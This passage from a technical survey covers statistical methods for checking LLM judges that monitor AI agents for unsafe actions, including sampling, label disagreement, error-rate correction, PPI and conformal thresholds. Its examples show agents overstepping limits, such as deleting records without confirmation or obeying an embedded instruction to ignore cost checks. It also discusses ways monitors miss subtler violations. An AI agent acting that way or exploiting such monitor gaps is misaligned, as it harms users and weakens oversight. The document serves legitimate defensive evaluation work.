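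The false alarms also changed one of the study's findings. When the smallest judge rated the answers, an instruction to reconcile conflicting documents appeared to triple Mistral-7B's rate of dangerous advice, from 18% to 57%. According to human labels, the rate barely changed, from 6% to 5%. These judges were small models with a short general prompt, and a frontier model with a written policy might do much better. A team could find out only by testing the judge on a corpus that includes safe answers that discuss danger.

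### Real, synthetic and paired trajectories

Only recorded actions of the team's own agent contain each kind of case in the right proportion. But they contain few violations, may include private data and can't include attacks nobody has tried. Synthetic trajectories can avoid all three problems, but someone has to decide how often each kind of case occurs in them.

Li and colleagues built *ATBench* entirely from synthetic trajectories. They classified risks by 8 sources, 14 ways an agent can fail and 10 kinds of harm. They also assembled 2,084 tools, mostly from public services and earlier datasets. For each trajectory, they gave a language model a combination of risks and some candidate tools, and it drafted a plan with the user's task, the steps and where the risk enters. They used further model calls to write the user's request, the agent's actions and replies, and the tools' responses.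 Automatic checks removed trajectories with malformed tool calls, implausible behaviour or labels that didn't fit the events.

Some plans spread the risk over two episodes. In one published example, the agent sets up a support group on a help-desk site. In the second episode, the user asks it to remove a colleague from the group and unassign his tickets. The agent reuses the group's identifier from the first episode and deletes the membership without asking for confirmation, which affects 14 active tickets.

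The researchers also created safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. The agent fails in the unsafe version, while in the safe version the risk is absent or the agent resists it or handles it correctly. A judge that reacts only to the topic or the tools will give both versions the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

Pairing makes the safe half of the benchmark unusually hard. GPT-5.4's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 199 of the 503 safe trajectories (40%). Gemini 3 Flash flagged about 92 (18%). These rates don't predict how often either model would interrupt an ordinary coding session, because near-misses are far more common in *ATBench* than in routine work.

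Pairs can also contain unintended clues. In two of the published safe examples, the agent ends by saying it can't continue. If most of the safe versions ended this way, a judge could score well by treating any refusal as safe. A team that generates its own pairs should include safe versions in which the agent completes the task.

There is some evidence that the synthetic trajectories resemble real ones. Three graduate students rated samples for realism and gave an average of 4.09 out of 5. Of the four aspects they rated, the users' requests had the lowest average. Li and colleagues think this is because simulated users tend to put all the background and conditions into a single message, whereas real users write shorter requests or spread them over several turns. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,000 further synthetic trajectories. Its accuracy on R-Judge, which they describe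 as a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, so the synthetic data contained useful information about real failures. Neither result concerns how often each kind of failure occurs, and the researchers warn against treating the synthetic distribution as that of deployed agents.

*EUDAIMONIA* combines 322 real messages, counted after removing duplicates, with 647 that language models rewrote from real near-misses, keeping the topic and tone but making a violation more likely. Seven annotators saw pairs of messages and had to say which one was real. For the rewrites that passed the naturalness filter, they chose correctly 29% of the time. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so this result suggests that the rewrites differed from real messages in some way that made them seem more human to the annotators, although Huang and colleagues conclude that people couldn't tell the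 two apart.

A team can use a weighted random sample of the agent's own actions to estimate the judge's error rates for the target population. It can also test the judge on safe and unsafe variants of those actions to find which distinctions the judge fails to make. The team should report the two results separately because the variants have no sampling weights.

### Who decides what counts as unsafe

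All these calculations treat the labels as correct. In *ATBench*, the labels came from the generation process. Five reviewers from the research team then checked all 1,000 trajectories, with two reviewing each one independently and a third settling disagreements. The reviewers changed only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts, four of them from unsafe to safe.

This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the reviewers were checking existing labels. People may accept a proposed answer that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The labels for the type of failure suggest that this happened. The reviewers changed 67 of these, or 13% of the unsafe trajectories, but three other annotators who labelled 50 unsafe trajectories from scratch disagreed with the final labels 33% of the time. There was no similar test for the distinction between safe and unsafe, so the rate of disagreement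 there could be well above the 0.5% that the reviewers corrected.

Some disagreements over labels are about policy rather than facts. In one *ATBench* trajectory, a user asks an agent to verify 500 email addresses, and an instruction embedded in the request says to ignore cost checks. The agent proceeds even though each verification costs 2.50. The benchmark labels this unsafe because it counts the embedded instruction as an attack and wasted money as a harm. A company that lets users authorise such spending might label it safe.

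The prompt for the general-purpose models tested on *ATBench* defined "unsafe" only as "The agent takes unsafe actions", which gave them little information about which policy applied. The human annotators worked from written guidelines and definitions of each category. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore reflect a different definition of "unsafe".

For a deployed agent, someone, such as the head of security, has to be responsible for the policy and decide disputed cases. The policy should be written down before labelling starts, but it will probably change as people apply it. Suppose it allows the agent to delete files it created. After 100 labels, the reviewers find a case where the agent deleted a report it had written three weeks earlier, which a colleague was now using. They decide that the exception covers only files from the current session. Earlier labels that relied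 on the old rule are now wrong. If 6 of 200 labels are wrong for this reason, a judge that applied the new policy perfectly would score only 97%. The team should record which version of the policy each label follows and review the earlier labels after every change. It's best to work through these changes on a pilot batch, before anyone labels the test set.

Even under a stable policy, careful people disagree about some cases. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) studied whether language models abandon a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments. GPT-4o judged whether each model had held its position, partly given in or fully given in. Two people labelled 30 items and agreed on 70% of them about whether the model had given in at all, with a kappa of 0.395. The judge's kappa with the human labels on the same items was between 0.405 and 0.469. Most disagreements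 between the judge and people were about whether a model had partly given in.

Au and Noronha conclude that ambiguous labels are the main source of error, not a systematic fault in the judge. The pattern of disagreements supports this, but 30 items is a very small sample. The standard error of the human kappa is about 0.17, so the study can't show whether the judge agrees with people better or worse than they agree with each other.

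Disagreement of this size limits the accuracy that any judge can appear to have. Suppose there is a right answer for every case, and each of two annotators finds it with probability a, making mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate annotators make independent errors and agree on 70% of binary labels, each is right about 82% of the time. A judge that was always right would therefore match each annotator only about 82% of the time. If the annotators make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a judge could score above 82% by repeating those mistakes.

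When there may be no right answer, a judge's accuracy can only mean agreement with the result of a stated procedure, such as a majority vote of three reviewers or a decision by the person responsible for the policy. The team should say which procedure it used and report results for contested cases separately. In the running example, suppose reviewers initially agreed on 180 of the 200 test actions and a senior reviewer decided the other 20. If the judge matched 171 of the agreed labels and 10 of the senior reviewer's, its accuracy would be 95% on the clear cases, 50% on the contested ones and 90.5% overall. If the team dropped the contested cases because their labels were unreliable, it would report 95% on a test set that again contained only easy cases.

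## How many labels does a safety claim need, and can a judge's errors be corrected?

The judge in the running example caught 40 of the 50 unsafe test actions. Even with correct labels and a representative sample, another 50 unsafe actions would probably give a slightly different count. A team that reports a sensitivity of 0.80 should therefore also say how far the true value could be from 0.80.

### Intervals and zero-miss bounds

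The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.69 to 0.91. It is unreliable when the estimated rate is near 0 or 1. If the judge had caught all 50 actions, the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 1.00 to 1.00.

The Wilson interval doesn't have this problem. It contains every possible true sensitivity p for which the observed share p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p rather than p̂. Solving for p gives

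[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 40 of 50, the interval is 0.67 to 0.89, so the judge may miss one unsafe action in three or one in nine. The specificity, 141 of 150, has an interval of 0.89 to 0.97. If the judge had caught all 50 unsafe actions, the interval for sensitivity would be 0.93 to 1.00. To measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points either way, the team would need about 250 unsafe actions.

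Many safety claims need only an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the judge misses none of n independent unsafe cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for m gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, m is 5.8%, and for larger n it is close to 3/n. (The Wilson interval allows a miss rate of up to 7.1% because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one side.) The table gives the number of unsafe cases needed for other limits.

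| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to fix the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the limit looks good enough, the chance of a false claim will exceed 5%.

These counts also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 50 unsafe actions come from ten scenarios that the team ran five times each. If the judge misses a disguised upload in one run, it will probably miss it in the other four. For a claim about new scenarios, the 50 actions are worth only

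n_eff = n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent cases, where r is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the judge's results on two runs of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.5, the 50 actions are worth about 17. With ρ = 1 they are worth ten, and catching all of them would still allow a miss rate of 26%. A judge that misses nothing gives the team no way to estimate ρ, so it is safest to count scenarios.

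Asking the judge for several verdicts on the same action doesn't create new cases. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) ran one judge five times on each test question and averaged the verdicts before calculating intervals, so each question counted once.

### Precision when unsafe actions are rare

Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe and the judge screens 100,000 actions. It flags 80 of the 100 unsafe actions and 5,994 of the 99,900 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 6%. Its precision is 80/6,074, or 1.3%, compared with 82% on the test set. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need about 100 hours to find the 80 unsafe actions.

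Even if the judge caught every unsafe action, its precision would rise only to 1.6%. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 6% to 0.08%. The zero-miss formula also applies to false alarms, and by that formula the team would need about 3,740 safe actions with no false alarms to show that the rate was that low.

Nor can the flagged share stand in for the rate of misbehaviour. At 6.07%, it is about 60 times the true rate.

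### Correcting the flagged share

An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can work back from the flagged share to the true rate. Let θ be the true share of unsafe actions. The judge flags some of the unsafe actions correctly and some of the safe ones by mistake:

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

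and therefore

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the rates from the fresh test set, the correction gives (0.06074 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.00074 / 0.74, or 0.1%, the true rate.

With the rates from its calibration set, the team would get a corrected rate of (0.06074 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.96 − 1), or about 2.4%. Self-evaluation leakage makes this rate 24 times too high. Almost all of the error comes from specificity, even though tuning inflated specificity by only two points. With a sensitivity of 0.92 and the correct specificity of 0.94, the result would be 0.09%. When unsafe actions are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects the result far more than a small error in sensitivity.

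For the same reason, 150 safe labels are far too few. If the judge had flagged ten of them instead of nine, the corrected rate would be −0.8%. If it had flagged eight, the rate would be 1.0%. Lee and colleagues give the general formula for the uncertainty. With N actions screened, a flagged share f, and the sensitivity and specificity abbreviated to Se and Sp,

SE = √( f(1 − f)/N + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m_safe + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m_unsafe ) / (Se + Sp − 1)

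where m_safe and m_unsafe are the numbers of safe and unsafe labels in the correction sample. In the example this comes to 2.6 percentage points, 26 times the rate that the team wants to measure. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms among 100,000 actions would leave a standard error of 0.1 points, as large as the rate itself.

Lee and colleagues turn this formula into a 95% interval. They first add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each error rate, and about two flagged and two unflagged verdicts to the counts behind the flagged share. This keeps the interval from being too narrow in small samples, much as the Wilson formula does. They also shift the centre slightly and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. In the running example, the interval for the true rate is 0 to about 4.5%.

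In simulations with 1,000 judged cases and 200 human labels, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. On real comparisons of chatbot answers, the corrected intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide on average.

They also describe how to divide labels between the two classes. The team labels about ten cases of each class as a pilot, estimates both error rates, and divides the whole budget so that

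safe labels / unsafe labels ≈ (1/f − 1) × √(false-positive rate / false-negative rate)

For the running example, the ratio is 8.5, which means 179 safe and 21 unsafe labels out of 200. This split would reduce the standard error only from 2.6 to 2.4 points.

The rule uses the share of actions the judge flags in place of the share that are actually unsafe, which works when the judge makes few errors relative to the true share. Here the full formula would give about 590 safe labels for each unsafe one, but a team that followed it would learn almost nothing about how many unsafe actions the judge misses.

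### Is it better to label the actions directly?

Some safety decisions need only a yes or no, for example on whether fewer than 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. They convert the permitted rate α into the flagged share one would expect at that rate:

α′ = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × α

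They then subtract a margin that covers the uncertainty in the flagged share and in both error rates. An agent passes only if its flagged share is below the result. With α = 1% in the running example, α′ is 6.7% and the margin is 3.2 points, so the agent passes only if the judge flags less than about 3.6% of its actions. But this judge would flag 6% even if every action were safe. The lowest limit this agent could pass is about 4.3%.

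Feng and colleagues' theorem allows the false certification rate to exceed the chosen 5% by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, although they describe their control of it as guaranteed. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and their main simulation uses a permitted failure rate of 25%. They also warn that using the same labels to choose the judge and run the test makes false certification more likely. A team that has to reuse labels should make the test stricter, for instance by testing each of five candidate judges at the 1% level.

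The team could instead ignore the judge and have people label 200 random actions. If 0.1% of actions were truly unsafe, about four in five samples of that size would contain no unsafe actions. From a sample with none, the team could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1.5%. Using the same number of labels to correct the judge gives a higher limit, 4.3%.

Lee and colleagues worked out when using labels to correct a judge's errors gives a lower-variance estimate than using them to measure the rate directly. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, correction does so only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. With both at 0.99, the range is about 1% to 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough for correction to be better at any true rate, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. These results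 assume large samples and an unlimited number of judge verdicts, so if anything they overstate the benefit of correction.

A clear advantage of the correction is that the share of unsafe cases can differ between the correction sample and the target population, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The team can therefore use a correction sample that is 25% unsafe for a population in which 0.1% of actions are unsafe. Lee and colleagues found that, under that condition, their estimate stayed unbiased while the alternatives they compared did not.

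The condition fails if the mix of easy and hard cases changes (the spectrum effect). In the previous section's stratified example, the judge flagged 35% of safe deletions and uploads but under 5% of other safe actions. If safe deletions and uploads became twice as common, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 6.0% to 7.3%. A team that still used the old specificity would see its corrected rate rise by 1.8 points, even though the agent was behaving no worse. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for such groups, correcting each group's rate and then combining the results, which requires enough labels for each group.

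### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines a few human labels with many verdicts, but without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures by how much the judge overstates the rate on a random labelled sample, and subtracts that amount from the overall flagged share:

estimate = flagged share − average of (verdict − label) over the labelled actions

Flags and unsafe labels count as 1, and passes and safe labels count as 0. Suppose reviewers label 2,000 random actions and find two unsafe ones, while the judge flags 122. The judge overstates the unsafe rate by (122 − 2)/2,000, or 6.0 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's overall flag rate of 6.07% gives an estimated unsafe rate of 0.07%.

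An improved version called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = unsafe share among labelled actions + λ × (flagged share among unlabelled actions − flagged share among labelled actions)

If the labelled sample happens to have a smaller share of flagged actions than the rest, it probably has a smaller share of unsafe ones too, so the formula raises the estimate. The analyst chooses the weight λ that minimises the estimate's variance. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge's verdicts out of the estimate.

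*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. The paper also compares the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using human labels for a random 10% of about 400 to 500 comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to exclude most possible win rates.

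GLIDE is a software library for such estimates, and the *Case Study* in its documentation applies PPI++ to agent safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 65.5% of the 568 agent trajectories in the R-Judge benchmark unsafe, while human experts had labelled 52.5% unsafe. GLIDE's developers then hid all but about 100 of the expert labels and tried to recover the 52.5% figure. They repeated this 1,000 times, hiding different labels each time.

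Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts almost always missed the true rate, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value. Intervals that combined verdicts with labels contained the true rate about as often as intended. The most precise method divided the trajectories into five application areas and took more labels from areas where the judge's verdicts varied more. With 100 labels, it was on average as precise as using 157 labels without a judge. The library's own developers ran this demonstration on a single dataset, but anyone can repeat it with the published code and data.

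The gain depends on how common unsafe cases are, and about half of R-Judge's cases are unsafe. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, if 25% of the running example's actions were unsafe and the team had a very large number of verdicts, 200 random labels combined with those verdicts would give as precise an estimate as about 450 labels alone. At a true rate of 0.1%, they would match only 202. The best λ is then 0.013, so PPI++ gives the verdicts almost no weight, because a flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 is weak evidence that an action is unsafe. Chen and colleagues' simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%.

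PPI also requires the labelled actions to be a random sample of the target population, or one drawn with known probabilities. The running example's test set doesn't qualify, because the team chose to include 50 unsafe and 150 safe actions. The judge flagged 49 of those 200 actions, so it appears to understate the unsafe rate by half a percentage point. Ordinary PPI would therefore raise the estimate from 6.07% to 6.6%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula lowers it to 0.1% using the same labels. Chen and colleagues leave changing populations to future work.

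When violations are rare, the judge is more useful for choosing which actions people should label than for improving an estimate from randomly chosen labels. The team can sample flagged and passed actions separately and weight the results, as in the earlier example of verification bias. In the example, variance is lowest when about a third of the labels go to flagged actions. Each label is then worth about 2.3 labels from a simple random sample, whereas PPI++ with random labels gains only 1%.

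With 3,000 labels, reviewers would check 1,000 flagged actions and find about 13 unsafe ones, which implies about 80 among all the flags. They would also check 2,000 passed actions, with about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing unsafe. If they found nothing, the zero-miss formula would give an upper limit of about 140 misses among the 93,926 passed actions. The overall unsafe rate would then be between roughly 0.08%, with no misses, and 0.22%, with 140, before allowing for chance variation in the 13 unsafe actions found. This method works even if the judge's error rates have changed since the last test, because the labels come from the same set of actions whose unsafe rate is being estimated.

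### Comparing two agents with one correction sample

Teams often want to know whether a new agent is safer than the old one. Labelling a separate correction sample for each agent takes twice as many labels, so a team may measure the judge's error rates only on the old agent and assume they also hold for the new one.

When both agents share the same error rates, the corrected difference between them simplifies to

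difference in true rates = difference in flagged shares / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Dividing by J enlarges any difference in flagged shares, including one that arises only because one agent is harder for the judge to assess.

Suppose 10% of the old agent's actions are unsafe and the judge catches 80% of them. The new agent is worse, with 12% unsafe, but its violations are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them. If the false-positive rate is 6% for both, the judge flags 13.4% of the old agent's actions and 12.5% of the new agent's. If the team corrected both figures using the judge's error rates on the old agent, it would report unsafe rates of 10.0% and 8.8% and conclude that the new agent was safer.

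Fiedler found a larger error of this kind with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy. In biology, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals, for two judges. A positive number favours Gemma.

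| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

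Applying the same judge error rates to Qwen and Gemma made a wrong conclusion much worse, and the interval did not reveal the problem. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction treated Gemma's lower acceptance rate as lower accuracy, and dividing by a J of about 0.38 made the apparent gap 2.6 times as large.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but Mistral Large's J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. With Mistral Large as judge, PPI++'s interval excluded the true value.

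Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, before sharing a correction sample. This check would have revealed the problem in biology, where the interval for the difference in J excluded zero with both judges. It would have missed the problem in mathematics, where the intervals included zero. The models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 with Gemma 4. The check also needs labels for both models, so sharing a sample saves much less labelling.

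A report that follows Fiedler's advice would state whether its rates are raw or corrected. For corrected rates, it would name the method, give the number of labels used, and state whether the compared models shared those labels. It would also give intervals for sensitivity, specificity and J, and state which sources of random variation they cover. If it compares models, it would include the difference in J between them, with an interval. If J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

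This case study covers two small models answering exam questions, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen when judges compare agents. But the same formula applies to any yes-or-no judge, and a new agent may well make mistakes that are harder for the judge to recognise.

### Thresholds that carry a guarantee

Each of these methods estimates a rate for a judge that is already fixed. A team whose judge returns a score can also work in the other direction, deciding what miss rate it will accept and setting the threshold to match. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method with a guarantee for this. For a limit of 10% on misses, the steps are:

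1. Fix the judge's prompt and model without using the labelled cases that will set the threshold.
2. Run the judge on n labelled unsafe cases and record the scores.
3. For each possible threshold, count the misses, meaning the cases that score below it, and calculate (misses + 1) / (n + 1).
4. Use the highest threshold at which this fraction is at most 0.10.

With 50 unsafe actions, the fraction is 5/51 (9.8%) for four misses and 6/51 (11.8%) for five. The team therefore picks the highest threshold at which the judge misses no more than four. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a single threshold.

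The guarantee assumes that the next unsafe action is equally likely to have any of the 51 scores, which include its own. Suppose the team already knew that score and chose the highest threshold that missed at most 10% of the 51 actions. The chance of missing the new action would then be at most 10%. The team doesn't know the score, so the rule adds 1 to the count of misses, as though the judge would miss the new action. The resulting threshold is the same as or lower than the one the team would choose if it knew the score.

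The argument requires a loss that never rises as the judge becomes stricter. Missed unsafe actions meet this condition, because lowering the threshold never adds to them. Precision can go up or down as the threshold moves, so the basic method doesn't cover it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the chosen threshold would change little if the data changed slightly.

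The team also has to define the loss over unsafe actions only. If the team counted misses as a share of all actions, a judge that flagged nothing would have a miss rate of only 0.1% and could meet a 1% limit.

The guarantee from conformal risk control is weaker than the zero-miss bound at the start of this section. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that it is an average over both the labelled data and the new case. If many teams each labelled 50 unsafe actions and set a threshold that missed exactly four, their true miss rates would average 9.8%, but about 43% of the teams would have a rate above 10%, and 5% would have a rate above 17%. Because the guarantee is only an average, a limit of 1% requires 99 unsafe cases without a miss, compared with 299 for a claim at 95% confidence about one particular judge. A team that plans to use one threshold for months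 will usually want the 95% confidence claim.

The labelled and new cases must also be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. In practice, the 50 labelled unsafe actions must differ from the next one only by chance. The judge would miss more unsafe actions than the limit allows if the team had already used those 50 to edit the prompt, or if reviewers had labelled only blatant violations.

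*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) acknowledges that real data may violate this assumption. An update to the agent can suddenly make it false, and so can an attacker who learns which actions the judge lets through. The calculated limit would still be 10%, because it depends only on the old scores.

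## Does accuracy on one corpus carry over to other agents, tasks and times?

Suppose the company in the running example moves its coding agent to a new model, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.44. If the judge still scores most unsafe actions higher than most safe ones, the team can fix this by lowering the threshold. If it no longer does, a lower threshold only replaces misses with false alarms, and the team needs a different prompt or model for the judge.

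### A shifted threshold or a lost ranking

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate.

Suppose the judge's scores follow one normal distribution for safe actions and another, equally wide, for unsafe ones. A sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94 then imply that the two means lie d = 2.40 standard deviations apart, and

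AUROC = Φ(d / √2) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows two ways in which the new agent could bring sensitivity down to 0.44.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Specificity after resetting the threshold for a sensitivity of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| New agent: all scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
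| New agent: only unsafe actions' scores fall by that much | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

If the new agent phrases its commands more blandly, the scores of safe and unsafe actions might all fall, and a lower threshold then restores both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. If only the unsafe actions' scores fall, perhaps because the new agent's violations are subtler, the team can catch 80% of them again only by accepting false alarms on 29% of safe actions instead of 6%. Sensitivity at the old threshold is the same in both cases, so the team needs labels for safe actions as well as unsafe ones to tell the cases apart. With 50 unsafe and 150 safe labels from the new agent, the AUROC has a standard error of 0.04 or less, which is usually small enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.84.

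In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They moved probes from a model judging an action to the same model choosing one, and found that nearly all that changed was the threshold the probes needed. In three representative cases, the average of sensitivity and specificity was only 0.50 to 0.52 with the original threshold, but 0.92 to 1.00 with a new one fitted on 12 scenarios. In a separate test on families of scenarios absent from the probes' training data, the best AUROC for each model was 0.76 to 0.88, which a new threshold cannot improve because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

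If a judge answers only yes or no, the team has no threshold to adjust. Prompting it to be stricter may have a similar effect, but the team has less control over how far the verdicts shift.

### Five judges on four collections of agent runs

In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) ran five judges on 5,219 trajectories from four public collections. One judge, JEV, is a model that answers fixed questions with scores and probabilities, while the other four are general language models that also write out their reasons. Every judge rated each trajectory from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (severe harm), and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

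R-Judge's records are mostly short, with a median of three steps, and the context determines whether the agent's behaviour is risky. ATBench500 is a 500-trajectory release of the synthetic benchmark *ATBench*. TraceSafe contains longer sequences of tool calls with inserted faults. MCPHunt tracks sensitive data, such as credentials, as an agent works across several connected services, and its longest trajectory has 112 steps.

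The table gives each judge's recall in percent, with its false-positive rate in brackets.

| Judge | R-Judge | ATBench500 | TraceSafe | MCPHunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 88.2 (0.8) | 77.3 (2.1) | 59.6 (4.2) | 31.2 (2.1) |
| JEV | 84.7 (7.5) | 99.2 (12.1) | 63.8 (25.1) | 69.1 (16.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3 (75.6) | 92.7 (78.4) | 69.1 (45.9) | 51.2 (26.2) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 79.3 (0.8) | 33.9 (0.4) | 22.0 (1.2) | 13.8 (1.2) |
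| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.7 (0.0) | 87.5 (0.0) | 10.8 (0.0) | 10.6 (0.3) |

GLM-5.2 caught almost nine in ten unsafe trajectories on R-Judge but fewer than one in three on MCPHunt, so testing it only on R-Judge would give a misleading estimate of its recall on MCPHunt. JEV's recall ranges from 99.2% on ATBench500 to 63.8% on TraceSafe.

Wang and Gao mainly compare judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because precision depends on the share of trajectories that are unsafe, F1 can change from one collection to another even when the judge's error rates don't. In MCPHunt, 22% of trajectories are unsafe, compared with about half in the other collections. JEV's F1 on MCPHunt is 61, but with the same recall and false-positive rate it would be 74 if half the trajectories were unsafe.

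Recall and the false-positive rate together also give some information about how well a judge ranks trajectories. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. If GLM-5.2 ranked MCPHunt's trajectories as well as R-Judge's, its recall at a false-positive rate of 2.1% should be at least the 88% it reached on R-Judge at 0.8%. Its recall was 31%, so a shifted threshold can't fully explain the drop. A lower threshold might still recover some of the lost recall, but Wang and Gao report results only for a threshold of 3. In contrast, JEV's recall and false-positive rate were both higher on ATBench500 than on R-Judge, which a threshold shift alone could explain.

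Which judge is better also depends on the collection. On trajectories that both judges rated, GLM-5.2 had the higher F1 on R-Judge (by 5 points) and TraceSafe (by 7), while JEV had the higher F1 on ATBench500 (by 9) and MCPHunt (by 14). The 95% intervals for all four differences exclude zero. JEV's lead on trajectories with more than 16 steps (an F1 of 54.5 against 50.6) may reflect the collection rather than the length, because 1,195 of those 1,252 trajectories came from MCPHunt and GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead on the other 57.

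These rates exclude trajectories for which a judge returned no valid verdict. In all four collections, GLM-5.2, Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more likely to return no valid verdict when the trajectory was unsafe. Of the 250 unsafe trajectories in ATBench500, DeepSeek V4 Pro rated only 16 and caught 14, which gives its recall of 87.5%. GLM-5.2 gave no valid verdict on 69 of the same 250. Its recall on them is 56% if a missing verdict lets the agent continue and 84% if a missing verdict stops the agent. On MCPHunt, GLM-5.2's figures are 28% and 38%, so missing verdicts don't explain its poor result there.

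The labels may partly explain why all five judges had their lowest recall on TraceSafe and MCPHunt. Wang and Gao revised the labels of these two collections, for instance so that an agent that had resisted an attack no longer counted as unsafe, but kept the original labels of R-Judge and ATBench500. If some safe trajectories are still labelled unsafe after the revision, the judges' true recall is higher than the table suggests. Wang and Gao acknowledge that the revision affects their results and recommend that future studies have the labels independently reviewed.

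Accuracy on one of the four collections doesn't carry over to another, but the comparison can't show which difference is responsible, because the collections differ in tasks, length, labels and probably difficulty. Young's public and new prompts also differed in several ways at once.

### The same content in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of model replies. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 replies, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news item and a story. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels in 99 to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed what was harmful. Four judges rated all the versions.

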